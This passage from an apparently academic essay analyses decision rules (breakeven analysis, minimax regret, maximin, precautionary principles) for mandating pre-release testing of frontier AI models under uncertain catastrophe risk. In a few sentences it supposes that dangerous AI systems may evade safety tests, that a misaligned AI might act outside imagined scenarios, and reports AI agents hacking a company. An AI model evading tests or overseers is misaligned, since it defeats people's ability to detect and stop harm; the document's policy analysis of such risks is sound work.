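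The agencies counted attacks prevented, without separately estimating how effective the rule would be. In the formula, they solved for rp, the chance that an attack would have happened and the rule stopped it. The number of years therefore makes the rule look easier to justify than it is. If the card readers stopped one attack in ten, the rule would break even only if attacks of that size would otherwise happen about every 13 years. The 0.2 points for the testing mandate also combine the probability of catastrophe with the detection rate. At a detection rate of 20%, one system in a hundred would have to be catastrophic for the mandate to break even.

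The Coast Guard also wrote that its rule would be worthwhile if it lowered the likelihood of a successful attack by more than 1% a year. That is true only if "1%" means one percentage point. If the yearly chance of an attack were 2%, cutting it by 1%, to 1.98%, would save about $0.7 million a year, far less than the rule's $26.5 million cost. A regulator who says that a test need only "reduce the risk by 1%" creates the same ambiguity.

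The cargo rule had by far the highest breakeven rate, one airliner bombing prevented every two or three years. But the analysis probably understated the loss from an attack. When the TSA amended the rule in 2011, it said that its attack scenarios covered only direct costs, not effects on the wider economy. If those effects made the true loss ten times as large, preventing one attack every 26 years would have been enough.

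### What the critics found wrong

Sunstein himself criticizes such calculations when the agency has no bounds on the unknown quantity. He writes that an agency that regulates on that basis is "essentially opting for precaution, relying on a hunch, or stating the conclusion", and he applies this criticism to terrorism rules as well as financial ones. The Coast Guard's breakeven rate of one attack prevented every 130.9 years is useful only to someone with a reason to think that the card readers would prevent attacks more often than that.

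The method's main critic is another legal scholar, Farber (2014). In *Breaking Bad?*, he doubts that officials who cannot estimate a risk can reliably say how high or low it might be, though he does not examine the security rules one by one. His examples of disasters whose plausibility agencies misjudged are terrorists flying airliners into buildings, a massive blowout at a deep-water oil well and a tsunami causing a nuclear meltdown. Officials who have approved similar projects for years without an accident tend to treat the danger as negligible, and colleagues who agree with them rarely correct them. AI regulators are at risk of the same mistake, because no frontier model released so far has caused a catastrophe.

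Farber also warns against asking only whether the harm is more likely than not to exceed the breakeven point. Suppose the regulator in the running example thinks there is an 80% chance that p is 0.5% and a 20% chance that it is 5%. The probability is most likely below the breakeven point of 1%, but its average is 1.4%, so the mandate is worth about $0.6 billion more than doing nothing, even after accounting for false alarms. As with the five experts' estimates, the regulator should compare the average with p*.

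Farber's third complaint is that breakeven analysis encourages officials to treat a decision as a yes-or-no choice. When the Justice Department wrote standards to prevent rape in prisons, at a cost of $468.5 million a year, it calculated that they would break even if they reduced the number of victims by 1,671 a year, less than 1% of the total. Several commentators replied that standards that passed so easily should be stricter. The department declined to tighten them, for reasons Farber considers dubious. An agency considering a testing mandate could go wrong in the same way, by showing that a cheap 30-day review breaks even without asking whether a longer review, or a ban, would do better.

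For these reasons, Farber objects to making breakeven analysis the controlling test. He reads Sunstein as proposing this, which goes further than OMB's guidance. Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomes the method unless it diverts attention and money from measuring benefits. With AI, an agency would be tempted to neglect that measurement, because it can calculate a breakeven figure in an afternoon, whereas a study of how many dangerous systems a test catches could take years.

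### When the bounds settle the matter

In his 2024 article on Knightian uncertainty, Sunstein gives two cases that mark the limits of the method. In the first, a regulation, perhaps on cybersecurity, costs $100 million and brings benefits between $150 million and $5 billion, but nobody can say which part of that range is more likely. The regulation should still go ahead, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

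In the second case, the costs of a new technology lie anywhere between zero and $900 billion, and so do its benefits. Either might be much larger, and the costs could include human extinction. Nobody can assign probabilities to any of these outcomes. Sunstein says breakeven analysis cannot solve this problem. It would show only that the technology is worth having if its benefits exceed its costs, which the regulator already knows.

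The running example falls between these cases. The mandate costs $2 billion, and with p between 0.1% and 5% it prevents expected losses of between $0.2 billion and $10 billion. The cost lies inside that range, so the bounds do not settle the matter. Fairly modest changes in the other figures would settle it:

- If L is above $10 trillion, the breakeven probability is below 0.1%. The mandate then beats doing nothing at every value of p in the range, apart from the small effect of false alarms.
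- If r is below 4%, the breakeven probability is above 5%, and the mandate loses to doing nothing at every value in the range.

A regulator may therefore learn more from better estimates of L or r than from another survey about p. The first result does not count against a ban, however, because with a loss of $10 trillion, banning the release is better than testing for any p above about 0.2%.

When no bound helps, Sunstein rejects the rule that a regulator must meet a burden of proof before acting. He argues that this rule is arbitrary when the benefits of regulation could be very large, and notes that people sensibly buy insurance without knowing the odds. He accepts that in rare cases regulators may have to "pick", meaning choose without a reason to prefer either option, but this does not help an official who has to defend the choice in court.

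### Whether the method only moves the guess

The obvious objection to breakeven analysis is that it replaces a guess about p with guesses about r and L, and someone must still judge whether p is high enough. Sunstein's example of a rule to prevent a financial meltdown shows how badly this can turn out. The rule costs between $300 million and $5 billion, and estimates of the damage from a meltdown run from $150 billion to $51 trillion. To break even, the rule must cut the chance of a meltdown by somewhere between 0.0006 and 3.3 percentage points, depending on which estimates are used. Sunstein reports that some people doubt such an exercise can help at all.

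The same can happen with AI. Suppose the regulator can say only that the detection rate is between 5% and 40% and that the loss is between $200 billion and $5 trillion. The breakeven probability could then be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. That range spans a factor of 200, while the range for p, 0.1% to 5%, spans a factor of 50.

But the first half of the objection applies to any calculation of a mandate's expected value, since that also requires r and L. Breakeven analysis requires one fewer estimate because the regulator does not have to state p. The detection rate is also at least partly easier to investigate than p, because researchers can build models with known dangerous behaviour and see whether testers find it.

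The second half of the objection is stronger, because someone does have to compare p with the breakeven point. The usual reply is that judging whether p exceeds a threshold is easier than estimating p. A doctor may be unable to say whether a patient's chance of a heart attack is 12% or 18% and still be confident that it is above 5%. Even Farber concedes that judging a threshold is "less demanding", though he doubts that officials will do it well.

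How much easier breakeven analysis makes the decision depends on where the threshold falls. The five experts in the earlier example estimated p at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%. If the breakeven probability is 0.01%, all five agree that the mandate is better than nothing, and if it is 10%, all five agree that it is not. In either case, the regulator doesn't have to decide who is right. But if it is 1%, two estimates are above it, two are below it and one is equal to it. The regulator then has to work out which expert to believe, which the method was meant to avoid.

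A yes-or-no answer also leaves out information. Two experts who put p at 1.5% and 5% would both say that it exceeds the breakeven point of 1%, but the first should want the system tested and the second should want it forbidden. So the regulator should ask each expert about both breakeven points and how far p might be from each.

Even when the threshold falls in the middle of the estimates, a conditional justification gives critics specific claims to challenge. An agency could say it requires the test because it believes that p is at least 1%, that the test stops at least 20% of catastrophic systems, and that a catastrophe would cost at least $1 trillion. If experiments later showed that the test stops only 5% of catastrophic systems, the breakeven probability would rise to 4%. The agency would then have to improve the test, make it cheaper, or explain why it now believes that at least one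 system in 25 would cause a catastrophe.

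## Decision rules that use bounds on probability

In the running example, the breakeven probability of 1% falls inside the range of 0.1% to 5%, so comparing the two doesn't settle whether to impose the mandate. Economists and statisticians have proposed several rules for this situation. These rules require the regulator to supply the ends of the range, but not a best guess at where p lies between them.

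Call the ends pmin and pmax. Leaving out false alarms, a mandate changes the expected value by rpL − C. Because C equals rLp*, this is the same as

rL(p − p*).

When rL is $200 billion, the mandate's expected net benefit is zero at p* and rises by $2 billion with each percentage point of p. It is therefore -$1.8 billion if p is 0.1% and $8 billion if p is 5%.

### Four rules for one range

Under the strictest rule, unanimity, the regulator imposes the mandate only if it is better than having no mandate at every value of p in the range. The economist Truman Bewley developed a theory of choice along these lines in 1986. The mandate does worst at pmin, so it passes this test only if pmin is above p*. Here pmin is 0.1% and p* is 1%, so the regulator doesn't impose it. But having no mandate also fails the test, because the mandate is better at 5%. When neither option passes, Bewley's theory keeps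 the status quo. Two countries with identical evidence would therefore keep different policies if one already had a mandate and the other didn't.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, two economic theorists, proposed in 1989 to judge each option by its lowest expected value across the range of probabilities. Their rule explains a preference that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one whose mix they don't know, whichever colour wins. No single probability can account for this, since anyone who thinks red less likely than even in the second urn must think black more likely. Gilboa and Schmeidler replaced one of the standard conditions on rational choice with weaker ones. They proved that anyone who meets the revised set of conditions chooses as if they had a set of probabilities and rated each option by the lowest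 expected utility any of them gives.

A higher p makes both of the regulator's options worse, so each has its worst expected value at pmax. At 5%, that is −$31 billion without a mandate and −$23 billion with one. The regulator only has to check whether pmax exceeds p*, and it does. (Maximin is a harsher rule, because it compares the worst outcomes and ignores how likely they are.)

Leonid Hurwicz, another economist, suggested in 1951 that people could mix the best and worst cases, using a weight that expresses how pessimistic they are. Give the worst expected value a weight w and the best a weight 1 − w. Since expected value is a straight line in p, an option's score is then its expected value at the point

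w × pmax + (1 − w) × pmin.

The mandate is the better choice if this point lies above p*, which requires w to be more than 0.9 / 4.9, or about 18%. The evidence doesn't determine w, but the regulator only needs to decide whether the bad end of the range deserves more than that much weight.

In 1951 Savage proposed minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose maximum regret is smallest. The regret of an option is its shortfall from the best option available at the true value of p. The mandate's regret is largest at pmin, where it is rL(p* − pmin), or $1.8 billion. Without a mandate, regret is largest at pmax, where it is rL(pmax − p*), or $8 billion. (Counting false alarms changes these to about $2.0 billion and $7.8 billion.) The regulator therefore chooses the mandate. In general, the rule selects the mandate when the midpoint of the range from pmin to pmax exceeds p*.

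| Rule | Point compared with p* = 1% | Value in the example | Impose the mandate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Lower bound | 0.1% | No |
| Worst expected loss | Upper bound | 5% | Yes |
| Hurwicz | Weighted point | 0.1% to 5%, depending on w | Yes, if w is above 18% |
| Minimax regret | Midpoint | 2.55% | Yes |

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, introduced minimax regret to the study of policy choice in 2004, according to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026), a review of the work that followed. Opocher suggests thinking of the largest regret as the most a government might have to pay if it had to compensate people for its wrong decisions.

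Researchers in this field mostly prefer minimax regret to judging by the worst case. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that, in the problems it studies, a planner who follows the worst case keeps the existing treatment whatever the data show. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) repeats Manski's complaint that such pessimism is unreasonable. An AI regulator who judges by the worst case could face a similar problem when choosing between an untested release and a ban. The value of the ban is known to be zero, so the regulator would choose it until the upper bound on the probability of catastrophe fell below about 2%, however many reassuring results arrived before then.

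Minimax regret is less one-sided, but it also depends only on the ends of the range. Opocher notes that the worst cases behind such results are sometimes implausible. In the running example, a regulator who thinks 5% is barely credible must still give it as much influence as 0.1%.

Oddly, the rule also favours testing only some systems if the regulator has that option. Suppose many similar systems have the same unknown p, and the regulator chooses a share s of them by lot for testing. The average regret per system is $1.8 billion × s at the low end of the range for p and $8 billion × (1 − s) at the high end. The largest regret is smallest when these are equal, at s of about 82%. It is then $1.5 billion, compared with $1.8 billion if every system is tested. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) finds that splitting people between treatments remains optimal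 under a related criterion, which penalises the square of regret. For AI developers, a lottery would be hard to defend because untested companies would reach the market sooner than their rivals.

### What the comparisons assume

The comparisons with p* are this simple only because the regulator knows C, r and L, the expected loss rises linearly with p, and the detection rate is the same at every value of p.

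If the detection rate r is also uncertain, the rules treat it differently. If r is between 5% and 40%, a regulator who judges by the worst expected loss has to combine the highest p with the lowest r. At p = 5% and r = 5%, testing prevents $2.5 billion of expected losses and costs $2 billion, so the mandate is narrowly justified. If r could be as low as 3%, testing would cost more than the losses it prevents. Someone very pessimistic about both AI and tests may therefore reject testing.

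The largest regret without a mandate comes from having passed up a good test, and it is $18 billion at p = 5% and r = 40%. The largest regret with the mandate is still just under $2 billion, so minimax regret strongly favors the mandate. But that combination of p and r may be too optimistic, because a system capable enough to be very dangerous may also be better at evading the test.

### How other options change the choice

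Suppose the regulator can also ban the release. At p = 5%, the ban is the best option, and the regret is $31 billion without a mandate and $23 billion with one. At p = 0.1%, the ban has a regret of $19 billion. The ban therefore has the smallest maximum regret, so the minimax regret rule now leads to a ban rather than a mandate, as does minimising the worst expected loss. Hurwicz's rule leads to testing if w is between about 18% and 43%, and to a ban if w is higher. The unanimity rule still leaves the status quo in place.

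It is reasonable for a choice to change when a better option appears. But minimax regret can also change because of an option that nobody takes, an objection the statistician Herman Chernoff raised in 1954. Leave the ban aside, and suppose the developer proposes a wider release without testing. It would be worth $28 billion if no catastrophe happened, but it would double the probability of one. The regrets, in billions of dollars, are:

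| Option | Regret at p = 0.1% | Regret at p = 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Mandate | 8.8 | 0 | 8.8 |
| Wider release | 0 | 51.8 | 51.8 |

On this measure, the wider release is by far the worst option. Yet adding it to the options ranks having no mandate above the mandate, although neither has changed. This is because the wider release raises the regret of both at the low end of the probability range, where the mandate was already $1.8 billion worse than having no mandate.

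Under minimax regret, a company could weaken the case for testing by submitting a reckless plan it doesn't intend to carry out. Defenders of the rule can reply that regret ought to depend on what was possible, which is fair when the options are outside anyone's control. Here developers can add options, so a regulator who uses the rule should fix the list before hearing from them. The worst-expected-loss and Hurwicz rules avoid this problem because they score each option separately.

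### Where the bounds come from

Whether to mandate testing depends much more on the upper bound, pmax, than on the lower bound, pmin. If pmin is 0.1%, the worst-expected-loss rule favours the mandate when pmax is above 1%, and minimax regret favours it when pmax is above 1.9%. Lowering pmin to zero would barely change these thresholds.

Manski's work is largely about how to obtain bounds. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes "partial identification", the study of what data can establish when combined only with assumptions that people find credible. The answer is usually a range. Stronger assumptions narrow it, but more people will dispute them. Some ranges stay wide however much data researchers collect, because the data don't bear on what is unknown.

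Past safe releases of AI models put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe from the next model only if that model is no more dangerous than its predecessors. Manski uses the term "wishful extrapolation" for extrapolating from one case to another on an untenable assumption.

Regulators could instead use the lowest and highest answers from a panel of experts as the bounds, but a single expert can then decide the policy. If the highest of the five experts in the earlier example said 50% instead of 5%, the midpoint of the range would rise to 25%, more than twice the new mean.

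Experts who know a system well can also disagree widely. Price (2023), a philosopher, recalls in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 Space Shuttle launches, while engineers whom Richard Feynman surveyed after the Challenger disaster put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it, which the breakeven formula also implies. He concludes that people who want to disregard catastrophic risks from AI carry a heavier burden of proof than people who raise them. Judging by the worst expected loss leads to the same conclusion, because only evidence that pmax is below p* can then justify going without a mandate.

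### The collider bounds

Physicists had to produce upper bounds of this kind around 2000, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that the collider might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself and eventually consume the Earth. Two teams of physicists pointed out that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon still exists and stars do not explode unusually often.

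In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) examined the teams' claims. The table multiplies their bounds for ten years of operation by a world population of 6 billion.

| Evidence | Upper bound on p | Expected deaths if p equals the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Rate of exploding stars, main bound | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
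| Survival of the Moon, intermediate assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Survival of the Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

The study of exploding stars described its main bound as safe and stringent. Kent replied that a bound is not an estimate. He argued that a bound is reassuring enough by itself only if the experiment would be acceptable with the probability of catastrophe equal to that bound. No government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, so a bound that allows 120 expected deaths isn't enough. Kent's test applies the worst-expected-loss rule to a single experiment.

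The first paper by the team that used the Moon's survival to bound the risk wrongly described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The team withdrew such remarks after Kent objected, but as far as he knew, nobody at Brookhaven asked the government to reconsider its authorisation. In a note added in 2015, he pointed out that the Moon's survival is also poor evidence against a danger as large as the stated bound, because the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving it. Requiring the usual 95% confidence would make the bounds about three times higher.

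Kent wrote that the collider posed precisely zero risk if current theory was right, and he did not claim that it was dangerous. A harmless experiment can therefore fail his test because the evidence about it is weak. This is a drawback, but the rule also gives the people proposing the experiment a reason to find better evidence.

Kent's attempt to say how low the bound should be is less convincing for AI. British radiation guidelines allowed a yearly chance of at most one in a million for an accident that might kill about five people. Kent scaled this up to the whole of humanity and got a limit of about 1 in 10^15 a year. In the running example, where the loss is equivalent to 100,000 deaths, the same scaling gives a limit of 1 in 20 billion. Even the regulator's lower bound is 20 million times higher, so every release would be illegal. The standard is so strict because it leaves out the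 $20 billion benefit. Kent accepts that it is partly fair to criticize him for ignoring benefits, but he replies that the physicists had called their risk negligible, and a risk can be worth taking for its benefits without being negligible.

### When the argument for a bound is wrong

A very low bound can also fail because someone made a mistake in deriving it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of catastrophe on condition that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

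P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

In their example, a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. Readers think there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The risk from a flawed argument alone is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report.

Flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also count about 30 steps in the argument from exploding stars. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far more than a bound of 2 in 100 million. The Brookhaven collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. Observers can exist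 only where their planet has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion a year.

The Large Hadron Collider raised the same problem in a more extreme form. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who worked on the collider's safety spoke of a probability below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

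Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for a flawed argument should raise a risk estimate that is close to zero, because almost any alternative is higher. By the same logic, the correction hardly matters for a risk of 10%. They also argue that this reasoning does not forbid every action that can't be proven safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Price adds that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of forecasts for the whole technology, but people dispute whether it is true of a single release.

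A developer seeking to avoid a mandate might submit an argument that p is below one in a million. Suppose the regulator thinks the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and that p would be 5% if it were. The overall probability is then about 0.05%, which is some 500 times the developer's figure but still well below the breakeven point of 1%. Testing would be worth its cost only if the chance of a flaw reached about 20%. The regulator can therefore focus less on the developer's figure and more on how often similar arguments turn out to be wrong.

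A second, independent argument helps a great deal. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. But a developer and a government laboratory that run similar tests on the same model are likely to miss the same things.

### Scenarios and underwriters

AI regulators have nothing like the billions of years of natural experiments that cosmic rays gave physicists, and they may not have a complete list of what could go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to extend the list and attach numbers to it. The paper divides catastrophes into three classes: those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those people have neither observed nor imagined, which it describes as known to God alone. The aim is to imagine events in the last class before they happen.

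An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. Insurance underwriters, who price risks professionally, then estimate how likely the catastrophe is and how much it would cost. The agency combines their estimates with what is known from real events, publishes the result and starts another story. The writers and the underwriters work separately so that the underwriters can give a gripping but far-fetched story a very low probability. The exercise should continue as long as another round is worth its cost.

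The model behind the proposal treats catastrophes as sudden jumps in losses. Each kind occurs at an average yearly rate λ and costs ξ on average, so its expected yearly loss is λξ. The total expected loss is the sum over all kinds. An analyst who doesn't use scenarios accounts for an imagined risk only with probability π, and so underestimates its expected loss by (1 − π)λξ on average. For a $1 trillion catastrophe with a yearly rate of 0.5%, the expected loss is $5 billion a year. If π is 40%, the analyst misses an average of $3 billion of it.

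This doesn't prove that writing scenarios makes estimates more accurate. Carpenter and colleagues measure the other analyst's error against the underwriters' figures, and they assume that the underwriters' mistakes cancel out on average. Nobody can check that assumption for catastrophes that have never happened. The model also requires the average loss ξ to be finite.

The proposal has a working precedent. Since 2016 the US Treasury has run an annual exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from an invented terrorist attack. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) recommend a version for AI. They report that all but small insurers have had to take part since 2017, and that the terrorism insurance programme behind the exercise costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while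 a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion.

But the Treasury asks insurers what an attack would cost, not how likely it is. Its experience therefore supports using underwriters to estimate the loss, L, but AI regulators most lack an estimate of the probability, p. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to restrain exaggerated fears about AI, but that would require underwriters to judge probabilities well too.

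Even good probability estimates for individual scenarios would mainly help with the lower bound. If underwriters could defend a probability of at least 0.1% for each of 12 separate scenarios, pmin would rise to about 1.2%, and all four rules would favour the mandate over no mandate. The scenarios can't supply an upper bound, because their total leaves out any that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't cover these unimagined scenarios, and that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident about the ones they have missed.

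They identify other limits too. Their model assumes that catastrophes occur independently, but one attack may lead to others, and a power failure may spread to the financial system. Scenario writers tend to imagine disasters that resemble familiar ones. A misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with those of its overseers, might choose actions that the published scenarios do not cover. Keeping some scenarios secret would reduce that danger, but fewer people could then check them.

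### Looking for policies that tolerate error

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others developed at the RAND Corporation, is meant for cases where people can't agree on the bounds. Analysts model a proposed policy under thousands of combinations of assumptions, look for the conditions in which it fails, change the policy and try again. For the mandate, they might vary p from 0.1% to 5%, r from 5% to 40% and L from $200 billion to $5 trillion. With r and L at their lowest values, the mandate would prevent at most $0.5 billion of expected losses, so it would fail at every p in the range. The regulator could respond by requiring only tests that had reached a minimum detection rate in experiments. This method is good for finding a policy's weak points, but the share of runs in which the policy fails is not a probability of failure, because the analysts chose which combinations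 to run.

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim devised info-gap analysis, which starts from a best guess and measures how wrong it could be before the result became unacceptable. Suppose the regulator's best guess is p = 1%, where the expected values with and without the mandate are equal if one ignores false alarms. If the government will not accept an expected loss of more than $10 billion, it stays within that limit until p reaches 2.9% without a mandate and 3.4% with one. The mandate therefore leaves room for a larger error, though a ban would meet the requirement at any p. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has objected that the method examines only the neighbourhood of the best guess, which is of little use if the guess is poor. If the regulator started from 3% instead, an untested release would already exceed the limit.

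## Precaution and the maximin rule

Maximin uses no probabilities, unlike the rule of judging options by their worst expected loss. The regulator finds each option's worst possible outcome and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This only requires ranking the outcomes, without measuring how much worse one is than another.

Several legal scholars cite maximin to argue that governments should regulate AI before they know how dangerous it is. But a regulator who applied the rule strictly would reject most testing mandates.

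### What maximin chooses in the running example

| Option | Worst outcome, in billions of dollars | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Release forbidden | 0 | 1 |
| No mandate | −1,000 | 2 |
| Mandate | −1,002 | 3 |

The test lets 80% of catastrophic systems through. If one of them causes a catastrophe, society loses $1 trillion on top of the $2 billion it paid for testing and delay. Maximin therefore ranks testing below releasing systems untested, and a ban above both. Raising the detection rate from 20% to 99% would not change the ranking, because the worst outcome would still be possible.

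The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described a choice with the same structure in 1997, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. A lake seems to be dying. Some scientists think that adding iron acetate would save it, some that it will recover without treatment, and some that it will die either way. The death of the lake has a value of −12, and the chemical's harm to animals that drink the water has a value of −5. The worst outcome is −17 with the treatment and −12 without it, so maximin favours leaving the lake alone. Minimax regret favours the treatment, because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing.

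Hansson defends maximin here because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, and the treatment could make the worst case worse. His defence is harder to accept for AI testing, where the extra loss is only one five-hundredth of the catastrophe. A regulator could reasonably call the catastrophe equally bad with or without testing, but maximin would then favour neither option, and the regulator would need some other reason to impose the mandate.

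The result would change if the test caught every catastrophic system and the regulator stopped them all. The worst outcome with the mandate would then be a loss of $2 billion, and maximin would rank testing far above an untested release. Unless the government had ruled out a ban, maximin would still rank it first, because its worst outcome would be $2 billion better than that of testing.

The ban scores zero only because the example assumes it prevents the catastrophe. *Radical Optionality* warns that strict regulation could drive AI development to countries with less oversight. If a foreign developer could release an equally dangerous system, the worst outcome under a ban would also be a $1 trillion loss, and maximin would no longer favour it.

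### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

Hardly anyone thinks people should always use maximin. The encyclopedia gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

The political philosopher John Rawls used the rule in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to work out which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what position they would have in it. He called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances, and Sunstein quotes the three conditions he gave:

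- The person choosing cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
- The person cares very little, if at all, for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

Rawls thought that the case for maximin was strongest when all three held to the highest degree.

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a precautionary principle for public policy, under which governments should act to avoid the worst case when these conditions hold. He illustrated it with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should take the second. Gardiner added that the outcomes must be "realistic", so that only credible threats count, because otherwise anyone could block a policy by inventing a disaster.

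Elster had made a similar argument about nuclear power in 1983. He thought it rational to act as if the worst will happen when people face real uncertainty and the options have the same best consequences. Sunstein considers both this application and Gardiner's to genetically modified crops badly out of date, though he says this does not refute the general idea. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about precaution, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation match them better.

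### Whether AI release meets the conditions

The release of a frontier model meets the first condition fairly well, because the regulator has only a disputable range for the probability of catastrophe. But the case for maximin would be strongest if the regulator had no information about that probability, and even a disputable range provides some.

The condition about unacceptable outcomes is easier to satisfy. A loss equivalent to 100,000 deaths is hard to accept, and human extinction is much worse.

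A serious cyberattack is clearly a realistic threat, since AI agents hacked Hugging Face last summer, but the case that AI could cause extinction relies more on theory. Sunstein also notes a puzzle in requiring that a threat be realistic, because anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has given it a very low probability. A regulator who uses Gardiner's principle must therefore still make some judgments about probability.

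The most doubtful condition requires the regulator to care little about the gains. Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. One can defend the condition by reading it as the economist Jonathan Aldred does (cited in the encyclopedia), to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Many people would say that of extinction. It is much less plausible for a loss of $1 trillion, which the gains from 50 successful releases in the running example would match.

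How much a regulator has to give up also depends on the precaution. Testing costs $2 billion, a tenth of the system's benefit, while a ban forfeits the whole $20 billion. The condition is therefore much easier to meet for testing. But the reason for using maximin is to guarantee a tolerable minimum, and an imperfect test does not guarantee one. A ban does, but many people would care a great deal about losing the system's benefit.

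### The case for using maximin on AI

*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) makes the most direct case for applying the maximin rule to AI. Tokson argues that when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers can do best by choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. To critics who say governments should not restrict AI because of dangers nobody can quantify, he replies that governments already act on rough estimates about pandemics and climate change. He concludes that meaningful regulation of AI is better than waiting.

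But Tokson also writes that regulation is justified if it "reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk", which is a different standard from maximin. A test that stops one catastrophic system in five reduces the risk without improving the worst outcome. Tokson's example of a good first step, a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers, has the same limitation. His argument supports such measures if the aim is to make a catastrophe less likely, but under maximin a lower probability of catastrophe doesn't count in their favour.

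He also argues that experts can estimate the risk of extinction by multiplying three probabilities: that someone builds an AI more capable than humans, that its goals conflict with ours, and that it then wipes us out. He suggests estimating the last by looking at how often invasive species have driven native ones extinct. Estimates of 50%, 20% and 10%, for example, would give a 1% risk of extinction. Because the maximin rule ignores probabilities, the case for it weakens as such estimates become more reliable.

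In *Systemic Regulation of AI*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) call for a "precautionary, maximin approach" that would require approval of new AI systems before release. They do not think a large AI calamity is likely, but they find enough evidence to take the possibility seriously. Approval fits maximin better than a duty to test and report, because it lets an authority keep a system off the market. But an authority that applied maximin strictly would refuse every system that might cause a catastrophe, however good its test results.

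### Precaution in international law

Lawyers usually mean something less strict than the maximin rule by precaution. The best-known version is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, written by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists, goes further. It says that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment, and that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof.

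Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to address the threat of extinction from AI. They argue that precaution is now a general principle of international law because it has spread from environmental treaties to public health and dangerous technologies, and that the warnings from leading AI experts meet the principle's threshold of serious or irreversible damage. They add that the human right to life obliges states to protect people from such threats, including those from private companies.

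They compare AI with climate change in the early 1990s, when small island states feared that conclusive proof would arrive too late to save them. They also cite a 2011 opinion in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that states must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

The first step is the most disputed. As Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle. Some scholars still confine it to the environment. Even if the principle covers AI, courts disagree about whether it requires states to act or only permits them to.

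Druzin and colleagues would also put the burden of proof on developers, who have most of the relevant information. They argue that no AI product should reach the market until its potential adverse effects are fully understood. They concede that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks sufficient international support, and the International Court of Justice declined in 2010 to treat precaution as reversing the burden of proof. Requiring full understanding would also be close to a ban, since no developer fully understands a frontier model.

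The Rio wording supports a testing mandate better than maximin does because it covers cost-effective measures, which don't have to remove the worst case. Druzin and colleagues stress that a cost-effective measure is the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, which is different from weighing costs against benefits. But someone still has to choose that level, since the Rio wording doesn't specify one.

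### Sunstein's four objections

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty, in what he regards as ascending order of force.

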